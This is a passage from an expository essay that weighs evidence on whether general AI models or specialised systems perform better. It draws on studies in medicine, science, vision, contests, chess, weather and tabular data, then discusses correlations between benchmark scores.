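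That stage has weaknesses too. The questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask GPT, so they may suit general chatbots. The researchers also used the clinical tools through a web browser, because the companies offered no API, while they ran the general models with fixed settings. Hidden instructions or length limits in the browser versions could have affected the answers.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the companies objected more strongly. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to help build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stood by the study and said they had followed disclosure rules. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. Vishwanath and colleagues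 had released their scoring guide and some of the real questions, but not the full set.

UpToDate's complaint is fair, because nobody outside the team can check the best part of the study. A conflict of interest could have influenced the choice of questions, but it seems less likely to have influenced the clinicians, who didn't know which system they were rating.

### The opposite result

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that OpenEvidence did better than three general models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two are newer than the models OpenEvidence was compared with in the *Nature Medicine* study. The researchers took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and showed pairs of answers to 149 doctors in the relevant specialties, who didn't know which systems had written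 them. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence scored +39 for the quality of its sources and +25 for accuracy. On accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.

None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company collected the data and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and just over 1% of them completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors who had no account with it. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little guidance about how to answer, and they say the results don't show the best those models can do.

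The real questions in each study came from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system won. The source of the questions can't fully explain the results, because Feng and colleagues also tested questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence came first on those too, though it had trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points on HealthBench in the *Nature Medicine* study. The two studies used different versions of the systems. They also graded answers differently: in one, AI graders applied fixed criteria, while in the other, doctors chose between two answers. Either difference might account for the reversal.

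Other medical comparisons are also split. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a clinical tool that European regulators have certified as a medical device, on 20 fictional patient profiles. Seven breast cancer specialists ranked the treatment plans without knowing their source, and put ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 rankings. Its plans averaged 927 words, compared with 322 for OpenEvidence and 419 for Prof. Valmed, so the specialists may have been rewarding detail. ChatGPT also took 159 seconds per answer, while OpenEvidence took 9. If time is even a rough guide to computation, ChatGPT used much more of it.

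*First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that clinical tools outperformed general models on NOHARM, a set of 1,100 consultation tasks that measures harmful advice, though a reviewer for *Nature Medicine* described the best tool's margin as very narrow. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that when researchers repeated the test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the top system was Ask, a tool from the doctors' network Doximity. OpenEvidence disputed the accuracy of Doximity's score.

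By September, OpenEvidence had a new model, Darwin. According to company figures reported in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, a difference of two questions. The test has become too easy to separate the best systems.

Medicine therefore has no settled winner, but the results do show that a medical product won't necessarily beat a general model.

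### Laboratory science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science. A typical question includes an image, such as a spectrum, a microscope picture or a gel, and asks what the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four science models. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model scored 29.0%.

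All four science models belong to one family, Intern, from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Han and colleagues say they tested only four because few science models can handle the necessary images. They also say that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialising from differences in size and training. The Intern models were well behind the leading general ones, but this doesn't show that scientific training hurts performance.

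One of the four, Intern-S1-Pro, is on the other side of a second comparison. Its developers describe it as a generalist that can specialise. It is a trillion-parameter mixture of experts that learned over 100 scientific tasks alongside general text, image and agent work. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares it with a specialist, Biology-Instruction, on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models trained on the same underlying biological data, but Intern-S1-Pro's developers reworded its version to make the text more fluent.

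The generalist, Intern-S1-Pro, averaged 52.45 across the 21 tasks, and the specialist averaged 39.24. Intern-S1-Pro won 17 of the tasks, but two of those wins account for nearly half of the difference in averages. It scored 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on predicting how brightly a protein glows, and 72.70 to 19.79 on classifying enzymes. The specialist was much better at identifying families of non-coding RNA, 63.09 to 34.50.

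Few comparisons control for data this well, but the general model was also larger than the specialist. Its developers credit both its size and its stronger general reasoning. The experiment can't separate the two, so a general model of the specialist's size might have lost.

In the same report, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two other general models without this biological training scored between 6.2 and 12.0 on the same tasks. The specialist that lost to Intern-S1-Pro was therefore far ahead of some of the best general models of the time. Breadth didn't make up for missing data, but it also didn't stop Intern-S1-Pro from using the biological data it was trained on.

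Comparing Intern-S1-Pro with Kimi K2.5, a general model that also has a trillion parameters, gives a rough idea of how much general ability was lost through scientific training. Intern-S1-Pro beat Kimi on eight of nine science benchmarks. On twelve general ones, Kimi won six, Intern-S1-Pro won five, and they split a test of reading text in English and Chinese. Kimi's clearest advantage was in programming, where it scored 85.0 to Intern-S1-Pro's 74.3. The two models differ in many other ways, but the scientific training seems to have produced a large gain in science with a modest loss in general ability.

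Shanghai AI Laboratory had to prevent interference to get these results. Its researchers worried that mixing structured scientific data with ordinary text would cause negative transfer, so they rewrote the scientific data as prose and gave each kind of training example its own opening instructions.

### Photographs of buildings

To predict how a flood or hurricane would affect a town, planners need to know how tall its buildings are and what they are made of. *Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes* (Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa, 2026) tested how well ten general models, with no extra training for the task, and four specialists could identify such attributes from photographs. The tests covered 15 combinations of place and attribute, including floors, walls, roofs and construction dates in Britain, Florida and seven other cities.

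No model was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on any of the 15 combinations. The best general model clearly beat the specialists in 15 of 22 comparisons, and neither was clearly ahead in the other seven. Picking the best of ten general models favours the generalists somewhat, because the top score on a small test is partly due to luck. But Claude had the highest or joint-highest score on 10 of the 15 combinations, so luck is unlikely to explain the pattern.

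The specialists tended to struggle on photographs unlike those they had trained on. RoofNet, which identifies roof materials, scored 48.2% in the seven cities and 15.3% in Florida, where always answering "asphalt shingle" would have scored higher. BMAT, a specialist in wall materials, matched the best generalist on Google's street photographs of London, one of the cities in its training data, but fell clearly behind on photographs from another source, even though they included several more of its training cities. Narrow training can therefore make a specialist less accurate within its own speciality when the inputs change.

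Size doesn't fully explain these results, because one of the general models, Qwen3-VL-8B, ran on a laptop and scored 81% on counting floors in London, compared with 33% for BRAILS++, a specialist trained on American images. But another specialist, trained on photographs of the seven cities, scored 89%. Programs that outline whatever object a user names remained competitive with the general models at counting windows, doors and balconies.

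### Mathematics and programming

AI companies first did well in mathematics contests with purpose-built systems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two of them on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

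A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35, writing their proofs in English within the contest's time limit. OpenAI described its model as experimental and general-purpose, with no methods specific to the contest. Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model, but trained it further on mathematical reasoning and gave it hints about Olympiad problems, so its result is weaker evidence for generalists than OpenAI's. Aristotle, a specialist system that the company Harmonic built for formal proofs, also solved five of the problems.

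OpenAI's researchers compared specialized and general models more directly, in programming. To build the specialized system, o1-ioi, they trained o1, a general reasoning model, further on code and designed a strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. o1-ioi wrote thousands of programs for each part of a problem, grouped similar ones and chose which to submit. It scored 213 points within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the threshold for gold. OpenAI's next general model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit and without the hand-designed strategy.

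The general model o3 clearly overtook a specialist made from its predecessor, o1. However, o3 was newer and had more training, so the result doesn't show that specialising o1 was a mistake. Specialising had improved o1's results, although the advantage was temporary.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for universities, where the best human team solved 11. The system combined GPT-5 with an experimental reasoning model, and OpenAI said it had trained neither for the contest. GPT-5, which was already on sale as an everyday assistant, solved 11 of the problems.

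AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores on that year's Mathematical Olympiad, but a perfect score doesn't show that a system can do anything else. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents produced it, so it is poor evidence about any single model.

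Results from models that have also been tested in other fields are more useful. *Intern-S1-Pro* reports that GPT-5.2, which had the top HealthBench score in the *Nature Medicine* study, got every problem right on AIME 2025, a hard American mathematics exam. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. The same model came second of the 28 tested on Han and colleagues' laboratory questions. These scores show that one model can do well at very different kinds of work, but they count against the specialist-advantage claim only where no specialist can match them.

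### Learning unfamiliar games

Goldfeder and colleagues, who want the field to give up on generality, propose measuring AI by how quickly it acquires new skills. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures this in a limited setting. Its series began in 2019 with a test by Chollet, who had argued two years earlier that general intelligence doesn't exist. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of the series as tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI".

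Each task is a small video game on a 64-by-64 grid. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, the player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does, what it controls and how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. The organisers have published 25 games and are holding back another 110 for testing, according to *Schema* (2026).

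The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game, so *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions a player spends exploring as well as those spent carrying out a plan. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a actions, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Levels that the model doesn't finish score zero. Suppose a game has five levels, so that the weights add up to 15, and a model finishes the first three with twice as many actions as the human baseline. It gets a quarter of the marks for those levels, or (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, which is 10%. With the same number of actions as the baseline, it would have scored 40%.

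When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, humans could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%. A model that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1%, so these models either rarely finished levels or took even more actions than that.

Eight months later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of new models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A model that finished everything would score 79% if it used about 12% more actions than the human baseline throughout. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the organisers verified this result. The adaptation added about 30 points, so much of a model's score can depend on the software around it. But both companies sell these models for general use, and even the standard-setup scores are a large improvement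 on those from March.

The test counts actions but not computing, so a model can use any amount of computing between moves. It also doesn't account for what the model learned beforehand. Developers can train a model on the public games or on similar ones they invent, which wouldn't reveal the answers to the hidden games but could teach it how such games tend to work. The rise from March to November may therefore reflect both better learning and more practice at this kind of puzzle. Working out a small game in one sitting also doesn't show that a model could learn a trade such as plumbing, or remember the game afterwards.

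Even so, the result counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' argument. They expected fast adaptation to come from abandoning generality and using different designs. But general models went from almost nothing to near-human efficiency in less than a year on a test built around AI's weaknesses.

### Scale and investment

Much of the general models' lead probably comes from size, money and newness. The general model was larger in the biology comparison and newer in the programming one. ChatGPT took about 18 times as long as OpenEvidence on each breast cancer case. On ARC-AGI-3, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports a score of 16.53 for a purpose-built system, but that system had nine hours on a single processor with no internet connection, and it played different games from the general models it was compared with.

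Small specialist models can do very well for their size. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, which Google made by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medicine. On medical images, MedGemma beat substantially larger general models, and the medical training only slightly reduced its scores on general tests. Its smallest version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison, so a hospital with a limited budget could reasonably prefer MedGemma.

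The joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* beat most of the specialists at their own tests even though all the models were the same size, so scale can't explain every win by a general model. Those models were small, however, and no published comparison of leading products is nearly as well controlled.

A defender of the specialist-advantage claim could reply that specialists would win with equal resources. That may be true of many tasks, but the original claim was about which system will be best, not which would be best if companies spent the same on both. Companies usually spend more on general models because they can spread the cost over customers in law, medicine, programming and other fields, while the maker of a medical tool has only medical customers. OpenEvidence had raised roughly $700 million in about a year, by Lazarus's account, but it is still small compared with the companies that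 build frontier models.

One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers suggested that this advantage may be temporary. General models currently improve so fast that specialist models based on older ones soon fall behind. If progress slowed, specialist models would have time to catch up, and the benefits of medical training might become visible.

Specialists can also avoid the disadvantage of scale by adapting the newest general model, which is their most plausible way to win. A company that added good private data to a frontier model would probably beat the original at the task those data cover, as the biology results suggest. The specialist-advantage claim would then be right about which product is best, but it would not be a reason for the field to stop building generalists, because the winning specialist would get most of its ability from one.

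## Comparisons that specialised systems win

Some of the best specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, forecast hurricanes and play chess, use little or nothing from a general language model. They are the best evidence for the claim that specialists have an advantage. But most have been tested mainly against other specialists, so their success doesn't always show that a generalist would have done worse.

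### Protein structure

AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules it is made of. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match, so positions that change together are probably close together.

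The designers also built geometry into the network. It keeps a record for every pair of positions and updates these records in triangles, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A later stage treats each amino acid as a rigid piece in space and produces the same shape whichever way the protein is turned. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had not yet published, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

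There is little direct evidence about how well a general model would predict full protein structures. A protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 non-hydrogen atoms, so a chatbot would have to write out about 7,200 coordinates that all fit together. The closest comparison is the biology tasks in *Intern-S1-Pro*, where a generalist beat a specialist after training on the same data. AlphaFold's lead might shrink in the same way, but those tasks didn't include predicting a full structure.

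### Hurricanes

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model. FGN takes in the two most recent snapshots of the global atmosphere, with wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at about a million grid points, and predicts the next one. It then feeds each prediction back in to extend the forecast by days. The model learned from decades of past weather and has no laws of fluid flow written into it.

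Forecasters need to know how uncertain a forecast is, so FGN produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ because of small random changes to the model. Training minimises a penalty called the continuous ranked probability score,

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is what happened, X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, and E means the average. Suppose a storm's winds reach 100 knots. A model that predicts 80 knots with certainty gets a penalty of 20. An ensemble split evenly between 80 and 120 also misses by 20 on average, but two of its forecasts drawn at random differ by 20 on average, so its penalty is 20 − 10 = 10. The score therefore rewards a model for admitting doubt when it doesn't know the answer.

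*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares FGN with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, and with a leading physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN gave the highest probability to the storm's actual path for 59% of storms, GenCast for 34% and the physics-based system for 7%. Both AI models tended to underestimate wind speeds.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports how DeepMind's hurricane model performed in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6, 2026. The model predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days. It only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and both were less accurate than a method that blends several models and corrects their biases. Google DeepMind (2026) says the model's three-day forecasts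 are as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October DeepMind's model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. One landfall is weak evidence, and Isaias was the year's only Atlantic hurricane (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). The averages are more convincing because the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, and because the model had also beaten the official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025.

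All of these opponents, including the human forecasters, were specialists too. The results show that a specialised AI model can beat older specialised methods, but no chatbot was tested. Testing one would be hard because dozens of measurements at a million points is far more data than chatbots normally process at once.

### Pulse sensors

Smartwatches and hospital finger clips measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how the light changes as blood flows past. In *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on these signals beat models trained on many kinds of time series, such as traffic, electricity use and share prices. The models used stretches of signal, typically 30 seconds long, to detect an irregular heartbeat, estimate blood pressure and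 do other medical tasks.

The specialists won 10 of the 23 tests, the general time-series models won 7.5, and traditional methods trained from scratch on each task won 5.5, with ties split. The specialists' largest leads included two by PulsePPG. It scored 93.9 on one test of detecting irregular heartbeats, compared with 87.8 for the best general model, and its average error in estimating heart rate on another test was 5.9 beats per minute, compared with 9.0.

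PulsePPG won 8 of the specialists' 10 tests, so the result depends heavily on that one model. In a second experiment, Kataria and colleagues left PulsePPG out and compared two specialist model families with two general ones. The general families won five of six classification tasks when the researchers retrained the whole model for each task.

When Kataria and colleagues froze specialist and general models and trained only a small final stage, a specialist was best on 8 of 11 vital-sign tasks, where the pulse directly reflects the answer. On blood chemistry, which the pulse reflects only indirectly if at all, specialists were best about a quarter of the time. With full retraining, specialists and generalists performed about equally well across the regression tasks, which involve estimating a number. Retraining a general model for one task turns it into a specialist, so the experiment compares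 two starting points for building a specialist.

### Chess

Chess is a better test because chatbots can play it. The usual measure of strength is an Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore corresponds to about 91%, with a draw counting as half a win.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026) had several language models play 32 games each against chess engines of different strengths. They also built QUEEN, which connects a small language model to a neural network from the chess engine Leela. They estimated each player's strength on the rating scale of the chess website Lichess. The Leela network's rating in the table comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026),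 which reports on the same experiment.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Median human international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Under the rating formula, Gemini would get about 1% of the points against Leela's network. The exact ratings depend on the opponents and the scale. *CHSM8* (2026) rates QUEEN at 2354 against the engine Stockfish, more than 300 points lower. Bhaskar and colleagues measured Gemini and the Leela network on the same scale, so a change of scale can't explain the whole gap between them.

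Chess requires looking ahead. A typical position has around 35 legal moves, so the next two moves by each side can be played in about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, ways. An engine can check that many positions quickly, and it skips lines that can't affect its choice. A language model that reasons in words is far slower. The explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in the experiment covered an average of 24 moves, counting both sides, although its hidden reasoning may have covered more.

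Language models can get through the opening of a game using what they already know about it. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models available in February 2026 play each other without tools. The players were roughly level at first, and differences between them emerged in the middle of the game. The weakest models often needed more than ten extra attempts per game because they proposed illegal moves, and only 10–20% of those attempts came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because the models had memorised standard openings.

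A small difference in accuracy also has a large effect over a whole game. On 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, compared with 89.0% for Gemini's. If mistakes are independent, QUEEN would make about one serious mistake every 40 moves, and Gemini would make more than four. QUEEN would get through a 40-move game without a serious mistake 31% of the time, and Gemini less than 1% of the time.

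Leela's network reached its rating without searching during play, so fast search during a game can't be the only reason specialists win. However, the network had learned from games in which search chose the moves. QUEEN improved in a similar way. In each of seven rounds, it analysed the positions after its most promising moves, another model combined the analyses, and QUEEN trained on the result, which raised its rating from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. Search during play still helps. *CHSM8* describes three models that scored 91–93% against a rival playing without search but only 48–60% when the rival could search, a difference of roughly 400 rating points.

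### Tables of data

Many organisations keep their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient. In *One Table, Many Queries*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared systems on three tasks that use such tables: predicting one column from the others, filling in missing entries, and generating artificial rows that resemble real ones. Their "generalists" handle all three tasks but are much narrower than a chatbot, and the comparison included no chatbots.

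Wang and colleagues compared each generalist with a portfolio of three specialists, one for each task. They ranked the systems on each task and judged each system by its lowest percentile, so that a strong result on one task couldn't make up for a weak one on another.

The specialist portfolio beat every generalist on fidelity, which measures how closely the results match the real numbers and their distribution. It also won on categorical data, but only three datasets were suitable for that comparison. However, two generalists beat it on utility, which measures how well a predictor performs after training on the generated or completed data. TabICLv2 won by about 16 percentile points and TabPFN-3 by about 14.

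One plausible reason for this split is that a model can predict missing values well without reproducing their distribution. Suppose half the people in a table earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000, and nothing else in the table indicates who earns which. Filling in each missing income as $50,000 minimises the average squared error, but nobody in the table earns that amount.

Interference between tasks is a less convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues trained five models on every combination of the three tasks, using five datasets. Training on a task improved performance on that task most, but adding generation also improved, on average, all six measures of filling gaps and five of seven measures of prediction. These benefits varied widely between models. Training on all three tasks gave the best overall prediction score, though training on only generation and prediction gave better generated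 data.

The researchers' code is in an account named after LimiX, and one of the generalists they tested is LimiX-2. This could have influenced the benchmark's design, but LimiX-2 lost to the specialists on fidelity and had no clear lead on utility.

### Cost and speed

A small specialised model can be the better choice even when it only matches a large general model's performance, because it can cost less to run. Suppose a company processes millions of similar invoices and building a specialised model costs $20,000. If that model processes each invoice for a cent less than the general one, the company recovers the building cost after two million invoices. The same calculation applies to translating product descriptions or any other task that repeats often enough.

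QUEEN has 4 billion parameters, which Bhaskar and colleagues put at about a thousandth of the size of the frontier models it beat. MedGemma also beat larger general models on medical images. Even smaller systems can compete on pulse signals. In one blood-pressure test, a simple statistical formula had an average error of 15.27, compared with 15.31 for the best specialist network and 15.36 for the best general one. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in each figure, so a developer would have little reason to use a network.

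Small size and training on one subject aren't enough. C1-4B, a chess model about the same size as QUEEN, lost all 32 games in Bhaskar and colleagues' test. According to *CHSM8*, its developers had trained it to solve chess problems, which didn't prepare it for whole games. QUEEN's success also required a lot of preparation. Each round of training began with about 400,000 positions, and the researchers used Stockfish to check the moves and a 27-billion-parameter language model to combine the explanations.

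Low cost is a good reason to use specialists, but the specialist-advantage claim is about which system does the task best.

### Specialised models and specialised methods

A specialised model has learned one kind of task, while a specialised method is a procedure or network design that suits only that kind. AlphaFold 2 and Stockfish are specialised in both ways. AlphaFold 2's network, for example, has facts about protein geometry built in. Many other specialised systems combine narrow training with a general method.

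*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a chess model made by training Llama, Meta's general language model design, on chess games. Its estimated rating was 2630, only about 50 points below a model that could read the whole board in both directions. PulsePPG uses a version of a network originally developed for photographs. AlphaFold 3 dropped much of its predecessor's built-in geometry. It places atoms directly using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, and learns from randomly rotated examples that a protein's orientation doesn't matter.

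FGN, a specialised weather forecasting system, learned patterns from data and beat one of the best physics-based systems, which contain equations that scientists worked out over more than a century. FGN's method is the more general of the two, so a specialised system's win can be evidence for general learning methods.

The choice of method still matters, because the best design for language may be a poor one for other data. Kataria and colleagues tested seven replacements for self-attention in a transformer for pulse signals. Self-attention lets different moments in the signal influence each other. When the models were trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal, each replacement beat the original on 10 to 14 of 16 tasks, with median gains of 0.8% to 9.0%. The advantage was smaller with a different kind of training, and none of the seven replacements is specific to pulse signals.

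How long a specialist's lead is likely to last depends partly on its source. If the lead comes from data, a generalist can train on the same data, as Intern-S1-Pro did in biology. If it comes from a procedure, such as checking millions of chess positions, more training examples may not be enough, and the generalist may need to run the procedure itself.

### Using specialists as tools

A chatbot that can run Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish just by passing it each position and copying its move. It could often build a strong chess program itself, since they are no longer hard to write.

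Someone who just wants a good move has little reason to look for a separate specialist when a generalist can use one as a tool. The specialist still chooses the move, so this doesn't refute the claim that specialists have an advantage. But it weakens the conclusion that developers should stop building generalists, because a generalist with tools can offer the specialist's strength alongside its other abilities.

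Tools help only if the generalist can use them properly. QUEEN's language model receives the Leela network's internal signals rather than a finished move, so it first had to learn to interpret them by answering questions about chess positions. An early version with this training chose an acceptable first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with 1.3% for a version that had the Leela network but not the training. Even the finished QUEEN rates 290 points below the Leela network it contains. Unlike that network, QUEEN explains its moves, but GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated QUEEN's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61, though it may have favoured its own answers.

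Hurricane forecasters with access to the best tool don't always produce the best forecast. The National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in 2025, but its official track forecasts were still less accurate than the model's in 2026. Lowry explains that forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because a track that jumps every few hours makes it harder to plan an evacuation. For predicting storm strength, a blend of several models did better than DeepMind's model alone. A generalist that has to combine specialists would similarly have to decide which one to trust and when to override it.

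When no suitable tool exists, or using one takes too long, the general system has to rely on its own ability, and the specialised system's lead matters again.

### Changes since 2024

The clearest change is in chess. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* reported that, of the language models it rated, only OpenAI's o3 played better than the average chess.com user, who was rated about 611. Less than a year later, Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201. Part of the difference comes from the tests, because the two ratings use different websites' scales and a 2023 estimate had already put GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 1750. Gemini's rating is about 450 points above that estimate. General models have narrowed the gap, but Leela's network, even without search, is still almost 800 points ahead of Gemini.

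For tables, general models now predict and fill in missing numbers well without extra training on the dataset, but specialists keep their lead on fidelity. Wang and colleagues tested the systems at one point in time, so their results don't show how quickly either gap is changing. The same is true of Kataria and colleagues' results for pulse signals, where the specialists' lead is already small after full retraining.

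General models show no sign of having caught up with specialised ones in weather forecasting or protein structure prediction, and the specialised models have kept improving. For 61% of the 2025 storms, FGN, released in 2025, gave the actual path a higher probability than GenCast did. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is also correcting its own AI model, which predicted storm strength worse than simple historical averages. Lowry reports that a correction introduced in August 2026 cut the model's error in storm strength to about a third of its previous level in the Centre's tests on 2025 storms.

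## Whether strength in one area goes with weakness in another

Stockfish and AlphaFold each do one job extremely well and nothing else. General models also differ in their strengths, but less starkly. If being good at one task usually made a model worse at others, the general models that are best at programming should tend to be poor at law or history. Researchers can check this against published test scores for hundreds of models.

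### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line, 0 when the two have no linear relationship, and −1 when the plot gives a falling straight line. A rank correlation uses each model's rank instead of its score.

Suppose four models have these invented scores:

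| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 60 |

The average on every test is 50. To correlate maths with coding, subtract 50 from each score, multiply the two results for each model, and add up the products:

(−30)(−10) + (−10)(−30) + (10)(30) + (30)(10) = 1,200.

If the two tests agreed perfectly, the total would be 2,000, so the correlation is 1,200/2,000, or 0.6. Law correlates at 0.8 with each of the other two.

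Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. Here the three weights are almost equal, so the first component is close to a plain average, and it accounts for 82% of the variation in the table. The second component is the difference between maths and coding, which accounts for 13%. If the tests had nothing to do with each other, each component would account for a third. In general, if every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

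(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

Psychologists call a dimension a general factor when it accounts for much of the variation and every test counts positively towards it. Many studies look for a general factor with factor analysis, a related method that tries to isolate the variation that tests share, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

In humans, strength in one mental ability tends to go with strength in others. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to have better memories and to be better at spatial puzzles. The average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variation in scores.

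### How closely AI test scores agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' scores on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories, such as maths and coding.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard on 12 tests, with subjects including everyday reasoning, maths, history, law and health. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary maths questions, so a low correlation can result from noisy tests as well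 as from a real difference between abilities.

These correlations are higher than the human ones, partly because the tests were longer and therefore less noisy. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a human test battery, since none measured spatial ability. Human verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60 on average, which is closer to the figure for the models.

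Newer and more varied tests give similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity in six domains, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models.

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, but the samples behind this finding consist of general models. Adding Stockfish and AlphaFold would lower the correlations between test scores, because each would have the top score on one test and no score worth reporting on the rest. The results are evidence about trade-offs among generalists, but they don't test the claim that specialists beat generalists.

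The figures for humans count mildly against the human-limits argument, which predicts weak correlations between unrelated fields. They can't refute it, because they measure only how people differ from each other. For example, nobody can find fish by echolocation, so everyone would fail a test of it and the scores wouldn't correlate with those on any other test.

### How progress can hide a trade-off

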